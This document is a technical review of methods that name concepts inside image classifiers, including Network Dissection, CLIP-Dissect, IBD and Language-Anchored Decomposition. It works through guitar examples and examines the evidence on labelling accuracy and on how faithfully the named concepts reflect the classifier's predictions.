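Software can do the labelling that these methods leave to the reader. Some tools label individual channels of a network, and others look for directions in activation space that match words. A third group replaces the end of the classifier with a layer whose outputs are named from the start. The tools differ in where the words come from, whether they change the classifier, and whether anyone checks how the named factor affects the prediction.

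### Labels for single channels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared each channel's activation map with pictures in which people had already outlined things. The pictures came from Broden, a collection that merges several annotated data sets and covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

To score a channel, they first find the value that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of all locations in the collection. They enlarge the channel's map to the size of each picture and mark every pixel above that value. For each concept in Broden, they then calculate the IoU of the channel's mask and the concept's mask (shared pixels divided by pixels in either), as Collins and colleagues later did for NMF maps. They count pixels across all pictures with annotations of the relevant type. The channel gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if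 that IoU is above 0.04. For example, if a channel's mask has 500 pixels, lamps fill 1,000, and 300 pixels belong to both, the IoU for "lamp" is 300 / 1,200, or 0.25.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a 2023 critique, objects that Bau and colleagues don't justify the cut-off of 0.04. It adds that their best examples reach only about 0.30, and that few channels even in a ResNet exceed 0.04. The cut-off is more lenient for smaller concepts. If lamps filled 500 pixels, an overlap of 39 pixels would be enough for the label, so more than nine tenths of the channel's mask could miss every lamp. If the concept filled 10,000 pixels, about four fifths of the mask would have to lie on it, and even a mask entirely inside the concept would score only 0.05.

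Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that most activated each channel of AlexNet, an early classifier. They counted only channels that people could interpret. In the highest convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because they can only come from Broden's annotations, which include too few words for simple colours and textures.

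They also tested whether single channels are worth labelling. They rotated AlexNet's activation space at random, which leaves the classifications unchanged if the next layer undoes the rotation. The number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%, so words fit channels much better than they fit random directions. NMF factors are not random directions, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether channels or factors are easier to name.

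Later tools dropped the fixed vocabulary. MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) learns from people's descriptions of the image regions that most activate a channel, then generates descriptions for new channels. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no human descriptions. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in an unlabelled set, and records the channel's average activation on each image. It then gives the channel the word whose scores best match the channel's activations.

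Cosine similarity between the two lists worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the channel. SoftWPMI, the measure used instead, focuses on images that strongly activate the channel and penalises words that fit images in general.

Oikarinen and Weng tested labeling methods on the last layer of a ResNet-50, where the correct label for each output is its class name. They used a language model to measure the cosine similarity between each label and the class name, which is near 1 for similar phrases. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.53, Network Dissection 0.30 and MILAN 0.28. CLIP-Dissect's score depended heavily on its word list, and was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words and 0.97 with the ImageNet class names.

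### How good are the labels?

No list of correct labels exists for the channels in hidden layers. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests each label by giving it to an image generator and checking whether the resulting pictures activate the channel. Its main score, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the channel more than a randomly chosen ordinary photograph does. On output channels, where the correct label is known, correct labels scored 0.98 to 0.99 and random ones 0.44 to 0.49.

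On the second-to-last layer of six networks, MILAN's labels averaged 0.44 to 0.65, not far from chance, while CLIP-Dissect's averaged 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT scored 0.73 to 0.96, but it had an advantage in this test because it chooses its labels by maximising an AUC. MILAN was at a disadvantage because it often produced descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard to turn into a picture. All the tools did worse in lower layers.

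A label that is too narrow can still score high in this test. Suppose a channel responds to every guitar neck, but a tool labels it "maple neck". The generator draws maple necks, the channel responds strongly, and the label scores as well as the correct one, "neck".

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measured how often such errors go unnoticed. They took correct labels, deleted half of the images each label covered, and checked whether the score fell. CoSy's AUC fell for only 53% of the channels, and its other score, the difference between average activations, fell for 60%. IoU, the measure Network Dissection uses, fell for 94%, and correlation fell for 99%. Network Dissection's measure is therefore sound in this respect, even if its cut-off is open to question.

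The opposite error is a label that is too broad. People miss it when they look only at the images that activate a channel most. If a channel responds to guitar necks, for example, the label "guitar part" fits all of those images. When Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the number of images that a correct label covered, the measure equivalent to this kind of human check, which Bau and colleagues had used, never fell.

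A better human study therefore needs images from the whole range of activations. Rating every image for a single label would cost about $600, so Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had people rate mainly the images that would affect the correlation most. The best labels overall came from Linear Explanations, a method that describes a channel as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The same format would suit a mixed NMF factor, since "body + neck" describes the vector (1, 1) in the earlier guitar example more accurately than either word alone.

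All of these scores measure what makes a channel respond, not how it affects the prediction. A channel could be correctly labeled "neck" and still have a weight of zero in the classifier head. If the head is linear, this effect is easy to calculate, because a channel's contribution to the class score is its average activation times its weight.

### Splitting the class weights into named parts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, calculated these contributions for channels labelled by Network Dissection, but only as a baseline for their own method. Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) names directions instead of single channels. It decomposes v, the list of weights that the head uses to score a class, whereas ICE, CRAFT and FACE decompose the activations.

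The method first needs a vector for each concept. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of 660 objects and parts from Broden to detect, from the activations at one grid location, whether the concept was present. The concept vector q is that classifier's weights, centred and scaled to length 1. As *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out, TCAV obtains its vectors in much the same way but tests them one at a time.

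IBD then writes the class weights as a sum of a few concept vectors and a remainder:

v = α₁q₁ + … + αₙqₙ + r, with every α positive.

It adds concepts one by one, each time choosing the one that leaves the shortest remainder r. Multiplying both sides by the pooled activations a of a picture, and adding the head's constant b, gives the class score:

score = α₁(q₁ · a) + … + αₙ(qₙ · a) + r · a + b.

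Suppose the class weights for "guitar" are (3, 1, 2), the vector for "neck" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "body" is (0, 0, 1). Then α is 3 for the neck and 2 for the body, and the remainder is (0, 1, 0). A picture with activations (2, 3, 1) gets 6 points from the neck, 2 from the body and 3 from the remainder, for a total of 11 before adding the constant. Calculating q · a at each grid location instead of for the whole picture gives a heat map for each concept.

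For a photograph that a network classified as a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3%, "table" 6.25% and the remainder 40.2%. For a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21.0% and the remainder 46.0%. The list for the garden also included "tail" and "sheep", perhaps because gardeners cut bushes into animal shapes.

Some explanations exposed doubtful reasons for a correct answer. VGG-16, for instance, recognised a crosswalk partly through the concept "airplane". ResNet-18 and VGG-16 both misclassified a recreation room where playing cards covered a table. ResNet-18 called it an art school, with the top concepts "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG-16 called it a cafeteria, with "table", "chair" and "map".

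The contributions always add up to the score because the remainder absorbs whatever the concepts leave over. Random vectors labelled "wall" and "sofa" would add up just as exactly, so the sum is no evidence that the names are right. The size of the remainder is more informative. For ResNet-50 on scenes it averaged 65.9%, which leaves about a third for all the named concepts together, so the named concepts in the two examples above account for more of the score than average.

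Even a small remainder would need careful interpretation. ResNet-18 has 512 channels in its last grid, so 512 independent vectors could reproduce any class weights exactly if negative coefficients were allowed. The remainder is meaningful because IBD uses only a few concepts and only positive coefficients. Similar concepts can also affect each other's results. If "sofa" and "cushion" have nearly the same vector, most of their shared contribution is attributed to the one added first, and the other may never be added.

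Zhou and colleagues evaluated IBD by asking people which of two explanations for the same prediction was more reasonable. On average, they preferred IBD to ordinary heat maps and to the baseline with labelled channels. People can judge whether "wall" is a sensible reason for "living room", but they can't see whether the classifier relied on it. C-Del removes factors and measures the effect on accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues didn't do this with concepts.

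### Words from CLIP instead of annotations

IBD's main drawback is that it needs annotated pictures. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) describes this as the usual drawback of a named basis, but adds that annotations may make the explanations more faithful. Concept vectors are easier to get from CLIP, because its text encoder turns any phrase into a vector.

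The difficulty is that an ordinary classifier has a different activation space from CLIP's. Text-to-Concept, which Moayeri and colleagues presented in 2023, connects the two with a linear map fitted on pictures that have passed through both networks. Suppose the map turns the classifier's activations a into Ma + m, which should be close to CLIP's vector for the same picture. The match with a phrase whose text vector is t is then

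t · (Ma + m) = (Mᵀt) · a + t · m.

The second term is the same for every picture, so Mᵀt acts as a concept vector for the phrase in the classifier's space. Nobody has to outline necks in the pictures, and the classifier doesn't change. However, the map is fitted to agree with CLIP, without using the classifier head. If CLIP doesn't distinguish necks from headstocks well, the vector for "neck" probably won't either. The vector may also point in a direction that the head hardly uses.

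SpLiCE, from 2024, expresses CLIP's image vectors as sums of a few word vectors with non-negative coefficients. In the notation A ≈ UWᵀ, the words fix W and the method calculates U. Language-Anchored Decomposition instead fixes the coefficients U and learns W. SpLiCE suits a classifier built on CLIP, but it can't be applied directly to a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, whose activations don't share a space with any text.

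Discover-then-Name, also from 2024, names its factors only after finding them. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors, gives each basis vector the word with the closest text vector, and trains a new linear classifier on the coefficients. Its factors are named because the method itself supplies the words, but it has no language anchoring.

Every factor has a closest word, however poor the match. If the best candidates for a factor were "fretboard", with a cosine of 0.21, and "ladder", with 0.20, the factor would be called "fretboard", and a reader who saw only the name wouldn't know that "ladder" matched almost as well. Reporting the cosine and the runner-up would help.

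### Building the words into the predictor

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, then calculates the label from them. In the original version (Koh et al., 2020), people annotate the training pictures with concepts such as wing colour. Label-free versions replace the annotations with concepts proposed by a language model and scored with CLIP. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) added a spatial version that also shows where in the picture each concept occurs.

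We can easily test how a concept affects the prediction in such a model. For example, we can set the score for "snow" to zero and recalculate the label. This is informative as long as the score carries only information about snow, which isn't guaranteed.

Akash and colleagues object that bottleneck models replace the classifier head with a newly trained predictor, so the explanation no longer describes the classifier that is in use. Suppose an existing classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, and the concept list contains only parts of dogs. A bottleneck model could reach similar accuracy by using ears and muzzles. Its explanations would describe the new model correctly but miss the old one's reliance on snow. The objection doesn't apply if the owner uses the bottleneck model instead of the original classifier.

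| Method | Source of the words | Does the classifier change? | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Annotated masks | No | Not part of the labelling |
| MILAN | Descriptions learned from people's | No | Not part of the labelling |
| CLIP-Dissect | Word list scored by CLIP | No | Not part of the labelling |
| IBD | Annotated masks | No, for ResNets | Share of the class score, without a deletion test |
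| Text-to-Concept | Phrases turned into vectors by CLIP | No | Not part of the mapping |
| SpLiCE | Word list turned into vectors by CLIP | No, but it explains CLIP's own vectors | Not part of the decomposition |
| Discover-then-Name | Closest word in CLIP's space | Yes, new linear classifier | Share of the new classifier's score |
| Concept bottleneck models | Annotations, or a language model and CLIP | Yes, new predictor | Can be tested directly in the new predictor |

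### Was there an earlier method with all three properties?

Akash and colleagues claim that no method before Language-Anchored Decomposition produced named, faithful concepts without modifying the model. They compare their method with channel labelling, unnamed factors and bottleneck models, but they do not discuss or cite IBD in their preprint.

IBD clearly has two of the three properties. Its concepts have names, and it explains ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 as they are. (For AlexNet and VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues replaced and retrained the last layers in one experiment.)

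Whether IBD is faithful depends on the standard. If a faithful method is one that calculates exactly how much each concept vector contributes to the class score and how much remains unexplained, then IBD already had all three properties in 2018. So did a cruder method, the baseline that combined Network Dissection's labels with each channel's contribution. TCAV also tests named concepts on an unmodified classifier and measures how the class score responds to them. If faithfulness instead means good results when concepts are inserted and deleted, IBD's faithfulness is unknown, because Zhou and colleagues didn't run such tests. Its average unexplained remainder of 65.9% gives some reason to expect a poor result.

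The claim is therefore too broad, but a narrower version holds up against IBD and TCAV, namely that Language-Anchored Decomposition names its factors without annotated examples, leaves the classifier unchanged and reports insertion and deletion scores. Akash and colleagues do mention the lack of annotation as an advantage, but it isn't one of the three properties in their claim. Removing the need for annotation may also be a smaller step than it seems, because IBD's formula works with any concept vectors, including those that Text-to-Concept derives from phrases. A similar paper, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), appeared two months before the preprint. It also splits a vision model into an encoder and a head and explains the model's behaviour with sets of human-understandable concepts.

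A direct comparison with IBD would be feasible, because both groups explained a ResNet-50 trained on the Places365 collection of scenes. The main obstacle is that IBD splits the weights of one class, while C-Ins and C-Del need activations that can be rebuilt and classified among all classes. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) offers a solution, since it includes IBD in an evaluation by turning the concept vectors into an extra layer that expresses the activations through the concepts plus a residue. The result would then depend heavily on whether the test kept the residue. Keeping it might let the classifier recognise the scene even after every named concept was gone, while dropping it might make the classifier fail before the first deletion.

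## How does Language-Anchored Decomposition fix a name before it learns the factor?

Language-Anchored Decomposition fixes the names by replacing U with a matrix S of CLIP scores, with one column per phrase, and then learning only W.

### Twenty-five phrases for each class

Akash and colleagues ask gpt-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, for exactly 25 visual descriptions of a class, each two or three words long. In the prompt, they allow parts, textures, shapes, surroundings and actions, but forbid the class name, its synonyms and generic words such as "object". The phrases for electric guitars include "metal strings" and "fret markers", but also "musician posture" and "stage lighting", so a name doesn't have to refer to a part of the guitar.

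A first filter uses simple word rules to remove phrases of the wrong length, generic terms, repeats and phrases that contain the class name. Phrases with a word from a list of visual attributes, such as colours and materials, can stay even if they partly overlap with the class name.

A second filter averages the CLIP vectors of up to 100 photographs of the class and ranks the phrases by their cosine similarity to that average. It then goes down the ranking and keeps a phrase only if its text vector has a cosine similarity below 0.80 with the text vector of every phrase already kept. For example, if "wooden neck" and "maple neck" had a similarity of 0.85, only the higher-ranked one would stay.

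When the filters leave fewer than 25 phrases, the program requests more and bans the ones it already has. If ten rounds aren't enough, it runs up to five more without the CLIP filter, so the list can include near-duplicates. Some phrases in the preprint's figures break the rules. "Ambulance text" contains the name of its class, and "crowd in the background", a phrase for basketball, has four words.

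The procedure follows *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, in which Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for a class's important features, the things commonly seen around it and its broader categories. They also removed phrases that CLIP didn't clearly find in the training photographs. Language-Anchored Decomposition favors phrases that fit the photographs but sets no minimum fit, so every class gets 25 phrases even if its photographs don't show 25 distinct things. Neither of its filters uses the classifier. If the classifier relies on something the language model didn't list, no factor will be named after it.

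### A red circle at each location

CLIP normally scores a whole picture, but S needs a score for each grid location. Akash and colleagues therefore draw a thin red circle around one location at a time. With a 7 by 7 grid, this produces 49 copies of each photograph. The score of phrase k at location p is the cosine between two CLIP vectors, one for the copy with the circle at p and one for the text "a photo of" followed by the phrase:

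S_pk = cos(image vector with circle at p, text vector of phrase k).

For 100 guitar photographs, S has 4,900 rows and 25 columns. Its rows correspond to the rows of A, so each location has both a list of activations and a list of phrase scores.

The maps come from Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, who used them to train their spatial concept bottleneck model.

Red circles work because CLIP learned from internet pictures, in which people sometimes circle things. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) tested them by giving CLIP photographs of birds, with points marked on each bird and a list of part names to match to the points. A large CLIP model matched 46.5% of the names correctly when each point was circled, compared with 15.8% when the picture was cropped around each point and 8.2% for guessing. An extra step that balanced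 the scores across names and points raised the result for circles to 58.2%. Crops may do worse because they remove the surroundings.

Smaller models are much less accurate. Akash and colleagues use ViT-B/16, a CLIP model that placed only 22.2% of the names correctly on birds and 34.0% on a second collection of animals, even with the balancing step. They also prefer a version trained on a different image set, LAION-2B, which Shtedritski and colleagues didn't test at that size. LAION-2B made little difference for a smaller model, but it lowered a larger model's accuracy on birds from 47.9% to 33.9%. The maps in S are therefore probably rough, especially for small parts that lie close together. Each basis vector is fitted to thousands of locations, so the maps don't have to be right at every one, but consistent mistakes won't average out.

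The circle can also change what CLIP recognises. When Shtedritski and colleagues drew one on pictures of people, ViT-B/16 put 56.0% of the pictures in a criminal category, up from 23.9% without the circle. The circle might affect a phrase such as "musician posture" in a similar way.

CLIP's scores also tend to fall in a narrow range. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports that scores for matching pictures and captions cluster around 30 after scaling. With CLIP's usual scaling factor of 100, that is a cosine of about 0.30, so even good matches score far below the maximum of 1. Negative scores seem to be rare. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposes a measure of caption quality, reports none in four collections of pictures and captions.

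### Learning a direction for each phrase

Once S is fixed, the algorithm solves

minimise ½‖A − SWᵀ‖_F² over W ≥ 0.

In the earlier guitar example, the body location has activations (4, 0) in the full shot and (2, 0) in the close-up, and the neck location has (0, 2) and (0, 4). Suppose CLIP marks both parts perfectly, so that S is (1, 0) at each body location and (0, 1) at each neck location. The first column of S then corresponds to the phrase "body" and the second to "neck".

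Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explains that NMF splits into many small independent problems when one of its two matrices is fixed. Here each channel is one problem, so ResNet-34 has 512 problems with 25 unknowns each. Solving each one gives the non-negative mixture of phrase maps closest to that channel's activations.

Across the four locations, the body channel has activations 4, 0, 2 and 0, and the neck channel has 0, 2, 0 and 4. The "body" map is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the "neck" map is 0, 1, 0, 1. The best mixture for the body channel is 3 times the "body" map and none of the "neck" map. For the neck channel, it is 3 times the "neck" map and none of the "body" map. The basis vector for "body" is therefore (3, 0), and for "neck" it is (0, 3). Without S, the single factor fitted to the pooled rows mixed the two parts.

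A more realistic S might give each phrase 0.30 at its own part and 0.25 at the other. The basis vectors would then be about (5.9, 0) and (0, 5.9), which are longer but point in the same directions. The directions stay the same because W can't contain negative numbers. Giving the body channel some weight under "neck" would increase the error, so the channel goes entirely to the phrase whose map fits it better. In this example, CLIP only has to score each phrase higher at the right part than at the wrong one.

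A phrase can also drop out. If the list included "stage lighting" and CLIP gave it 0.5 at all four locations in the first version of the example, its best basis vector would be (0, 0), because adding it to either channel would put activation where there is none. Akash and colleagues say that the classifier's own features determine which named concepts survive in this way, and that the surviving concepts are "causally aligned with the decision". The calculation doesn't support the causal claim by itself, because it fits the activations without using the classifier head. A phrase can get a long basis vector by matching channels that the head ignores.

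### Why fixing S makes the problem convex

A minimisation problem is convex if moving in a straight line between any two allowed solutions never takes the error above the straight line between their errors. In such a problem, if no small change to a solution lowers the error, then no other allowed solution has a lower error.

Ordinary NMF isn't convex. If it were, the point halfway between two exact factorisations would also be exact. The pooled guitar table A, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has one exact factorisation with U = A and W = I, and another with U = I and W = A. Halfway between them, both U and W have the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Their product has the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), so every entry is wrong by 0.5.

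The difficulty comes from multiplying two unknowns. When S is fixed, only W is unknown, and the reconstruction SWᵀ is linear in W. Averaging two choices of W therefore averages their reconstructions, and the squared error of the averaged reconstruction is never larger than the average of the two squared errors. The averaged W also satisfies W ≥ 0, because the average of non-negative numbers is non-negative.

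Ordinary NMF is likewise convex in one matrix when the other is fixed, which is why CRAFT alternates between them. But *Nonnegative Factorization and The Maximum Edge Biclique Problem* (2008) points out that the problem stops being convex when an algorithm adjusts even one column of U together with the matching column of W. Vavasis (2007) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that exact NMF is NP-hard.

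To find W, Akash and colleagues take small steps that reduce the error and replace any negative entry with zero after each step:

W ← max(0, W − η(WSᵀS − AᵀS)).

The number η sets the step size. In the guitar example with perfect maps, η = 0.25 takes the first entry of the "body" vector from 0 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and so on towards 3. The steps converge to the lowest possible error as long as η is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of SᵀS. That eigenvalue is 2 in this example, so the limit on η is 1.

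The starting point therefore affects how long the calculation takes but not the lowest error it can reach. Fixing S also prevents factors from being reordered or rescaled, since column k of W must match the scores for phrase k. However, convexity doesn't guarantee a unique best W. If "maple neck" and "wooden neck" had identical maps, the algorithm could assign the direction (0, 3) to one phrase and nothing to the other, or (0, 1.5) to each, with the same error. The solution is unique if no column of S is a weighted sum of the others. Removing near-duplicate phrases helps, but phrases with different meanings can still have similar maps.

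The guarantee also holds only for a fixed S, because a different phrase list, CLIP model or set of photographs changes S and may change W. The problem would still be convex if S were full of random scores.

### Explaining a new photograph without CLIP

To explain a new photograph, the method keeps W fixed and estimates the coefficients from the photograph's activations by non-negative least squares, as ICE does. It doesn't use CLIP maps at this step. The phrases affect the calculation only through the basis vectors learned earlier, so replacing the phrases with column numbers wouldn't change the coefficients or heat maps.

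The program can start from the ordinary least-squares solution with negative coefficients set to zero, which isn't always the best non-negative solution. Further small steps would reach the best one, but Akash and colleagues treat them as optional.

We can now explain the guitar close-up as a new photograph. Its neck location has activations (0, 4), so with the basis vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), it gets a coefficient of 4/3 on "neck" and 0 on "body". The neck in the full shot gets 2/3 on "neck". CLIP gave both necks a score of 1, so the difference comes from the classifier's activations.

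Re-estimating the coefficients can also sharpen a blurred map. With CLIP scores of 0.30 and 0.25, the neck in the close-up would get about 0.68 on "neck" and 0 on "body". Akash and colleagues show a similar change in 50 images, where the concept scores are fairly uniform before the fit and more spread out afterwards. They take this as evidence that the classifier's activations, rather than CLIP, determine the final maps. The change reasonably supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the names are still right.

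In a new photograph, the "neck" map is reliable only if the learned direction (0, 3) responds to necks and to little else. In the earlier photograph of a guitar body on a wooden table, the table's activations of (0.5, 0.3) would give it a coefficient of 0.1 on "neck". CLIP might have given the phrase a low score there, but the method doesn't use CLIP at this stage.

### From coefficients to a list of contributions

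For each photograph, the method produces a list of phrases, each with a heat map and a percentage. If u_k is the column of coefficients for phrase k, and w_k its basis vector, its contribution is

c_k = ‖u_k‖ ‖w_k‖ / Σ_j ‖u_j‖ ‖w_j‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The top line is the size of phrase k's part of the reconstruction, and the bottom line is the sum of the sizes for all the phrases. In the close-up, "body" has a size of 2/3 × 3 = 2 and "neck" has a size of 4/3 × 3 = 4, so they contribute 33% and 67%. In the full shot, "body" contributes 67% and "neck" 33%.

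These percentages don't measure the effect on the prediction, because the formula leaves out the classifier head. If the head gave the body channel a weight of 1 and the neck channel a weight of 0, the necks would have no effect on the class score, but the formula would still assign "neck" 67% in the close-up.

The formula also assigns more credit to a factor concentrated in one place. Suppose a phrase has a coefficient of 4 at one location in one photograph, and a coefficient of 1 at each of four locations in another. The lengths are 4 and 2, but both patterns have the same average over the grid, so after pooling, the phrase would add the same amount to the class score in both photographs.

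The percentages always add up to 100, no matter how much of the activations the reconstruction misses. So a contribution of 30% means 30% of what the factors account for, which may be less than 30% of what the encoder computed.

### What a reader can do with the list

A reader can compare the phrase with the heat map without first studying a set of example crops. Akash and colleagues show a map labelled "drusen-like structures" for a retinal photograph of a patient with age-related macular degeneration. The map marks yellow deposits, a hallmark of the disease. If it had marked a blood vessel, a doctor could have seen that the label and the map didn't match.

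The list also makes it easy to check the same factor in many photographs. Someone worried that the guitar classifier relies on concert scenes could look up the map and percentage for "stage lighting" in each photograph, then test this by removing that factor and running the head again. The same test would work with unnamed factors, but someone would first have to identify which one corresponds to stage lighting.

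Such comparisons work within one class, because each class has its own phrase list and its own W. If "metal strings" appeared in the lists for both electric guitars and violins, the two factors would share a name but have separately learned basis vectors. A difference between their percentages could then come from the basis vectors as well as the photographs.

### How long it takes

Akash and colleagues measured the time per class on one graphics card, using ResNet-34 and 25 factors.

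| Step | Time per class |
|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition: phrase list | about 15 s |
| Language-Anchored Decomposition: CLIP maps | 6.45 s |
| Language-Anchored Decomposition: fitting W | 0.03 s |
| CRAFT: fitting | 0.50 s |
| FACE: fitting | 2.60 s |

The fit is fast because S is fixed, so it doesn't have to alternate between U and W or run the classifier head. But a first run, including the phrase list and maps, takes about 21.5 seconds per class, roughly eight times as long as fitting FACE.

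The 6.45-second figure appears to be for a finer grid than the one used on ImageNet. In a separate test with 32 photographs, the maps took 6.37 seconds on a 14 by 14 grid and 1.88 seconds on the 7 by 7 grid. The finer grid needs 196 copies of each photograph instead of 49. Akash and colleagues used it for retinal photographs, where signs of disease can be very small.

Both slow steps run only once, and their results can be stored. S depends on the photographs, phrases, CLIP model and grid, but not on the classifier. A researcher could therefore reuse S to explain a second network with the same grid, and computing the new activations and fitting W would take only a fraction of a second. Estimating the coefficients for new photographs takes less than a hundredth of a second.

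## What do the measurements show when named and unnamed factors are compared?

When researchers add or remove factors and measure the classifier's accuracy, named factors do about as well as the best unnamed ones. In the main comparison, they score slightly above FACE on insertion, slightly below it on deletion, and above CRAFT and ICE on both. It is much less certain that the names contribute to these results.

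Akash and colleagues ran the comparison on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with ResNet-34, and on 364 of the 365 scene classes in Places365 with ResNet-50. They left out one scene because the network never recognised it. Every method used the same images and 25 factors per class. Accuracy in the table is the share of images that keep their label when the head classifies the rebuilt activations. The last two columns give the scores roughly converted into numbers of factors. The conversion uses the formulas in the FACE paper and assumes that each image gains or loses its label only once.

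| Data and method | Accuracy | C-Ins | C-Del | Factors added until the label returns | Factors removed until it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: Language-Anchored Decomposition | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet: FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet: CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet: ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Places365: Language-Anchored Decomposition | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
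| Places365: FACE | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Places365: CRAFT | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Places365: ICE | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 | 3.3 | 9.6 |

On deletion, FACE and the named method differ by about one factor out of 25. On insertion, both score close to the maximum of 0.98. A score of 0.973 means the top named factor alone restores the label in at least 82% of the pictures. Insertion is therefore an easy test, because one factor is usually enough for the head to rank "electric guitar" above every other class.

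Small differences in these scores depend on the setup. Bhusal and colleagues had earlier tested the three unnamed methods on ten ImageNet classes, also with ResNet-34 and 25 factors. Their C-Del scores were 0.891 for FACE, 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE, each about 0.05 or 0.06 lower than in the newer comparison. This shift is larger than the 0.037 gap between FACE and the named method on ImageNet, so comparing the named method's 0.902 with FACE's original 0.891 would give the wrong order. The three unnamed methods rank in the same order in both studies, so the large gaps between them look reliable.

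### Why does FACE lead on deletion?

Akash and colleagues attribute FACE's lead to its having fewer constraints. FACE adjusts both U and W to preserve the classifier's predictions, so it can capture any evidence the classifier uses, including evidence that no short phrase describes. The named method can use only directions that correspond to its 25 phrases. Akash and colleagues regard the named method's lower deletion score as an intended trade-off for having names.

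This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by subtracting from FACE's top factors whatever the named basis vectors can reproduce, then checking whether removing the remainder still changes the label. If it did, FACE's factors would contain evidence for the label that the phrases don't capture.

FACE might also lead because its factors are broader. Suppose a classifier can recognise a guitar from either the neck or the body, and every picture shows both. If an explanation has a separate factor for each part, the classifier keeps the label after the first deletion and loses it after the second. If another explanation has a mixed "body or neck" factor and a second factor for the stage, the classifier loses the label as soon as the mixed factor is deleted. The FACE paper's formula gives the explanation with separate factors a C-Del of 0.33 and the mixed one 0.67, although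 the one with separate factors describes the classifier better.

There are some signs that FACE works this way. Bhusal and colleagues measured how unevenly importance is spread over the factors, on a scale where 1 means a single factor has all of it. FACE scored 0.895 on ImageNet, CRAFT 0.835 and ICE 0.537. The guitar figure is also consistent with a broad factor, because FACE's Factor 1 marks a different region in each photograph. If a broad factor explains FACE's deletion results, it also makes FACE's factors harder to compare across images.

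### What happens without the anchor?

Akash and colleagues tested whether the phrases do more than supply labels by replacing the fixed S with learned coefficients while keeping the activations, the images and the number of factors the same. Accuracy stayed at 1.000, C-Ins fell from 0.973 to 0.942, and C-Del from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language anchor steers the factorisation towards directions that matter to the classifier, and that faithfulness "collapses" without it.

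The version without the anchor is almost the same method as ICE. Both apply plain NMF to individual grid locations, and their scores are similar, with ICE at 0.907 on insertion and 0.545 on deletion. The factors in CRAFT and FACE are also unnamed, yet these methods score 0.808 and 0.939 on deletion. So the experiment shows that anchoring greatly improves plain NMF on grid locations, but not that faithful factors need names, since FACE does better on deletion without them.

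With plain NMF, the label returns after about two factors are added but disappears only after about 13 are deleted, so the evidence seems to be spread over many factors, a few of which are enough to produce the label. Anchoring concentrates the evidence, but whether that makes an explanation more faithful depends on the classifier. If a network has many independent ways to recognise a guitar, deleting a few factors should not easily change its label.

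Replacing S also removes the language and frees the coefficients at the same time. A useful control would keep S fixed but fill it with the wrong scores, for example by shuffling CLIP's maps between locations or using phrases about kitchens to explain guitars. If deletion stayed near 0.9, the gain would come from fixing the coefficients rather than from the meaning of the phrases.

An extreme case shows that this could happen. Suppose CLIP gave every phrase a score of 0.25 at every location, so that S contained no information. One of the best solutions would put four times the class's average activation into a single basis vector and leave the other 24 empty. That factor would usually restore the label by itself, and removing it would leave nothing, so both scores would be close to their maximum. Its phrase might be "maple neck", but the factor would represent a typical guitar picture. Real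 CLIP scores vary, but only within a narrow range, so the shuffled control would be worth running.

The drop attributed to language could also come from a difference in starting points. Akash and colleagues start the named method from a structured initial guess but don't give the starting point of the version without the anchor. When Bhusal and colleagues gave FACE a random start instead of a structured one for the class "golf", its C-Del fell from 0.92 to 0.39. That drop is larger than the one attributed to language, although it comes from one class and another method.

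### Did every method rank its factors in the same way?

C-Ins and C-Del depend on the order in which factors are added or removed, so a fair comparison should use the same importance score for every method. Akash and colleagues don't specify which score they used for their results. The only one they define is each factor's share of the reconstruction, which is calculated without the classifier head and which they use to rank phrases for single photographs.

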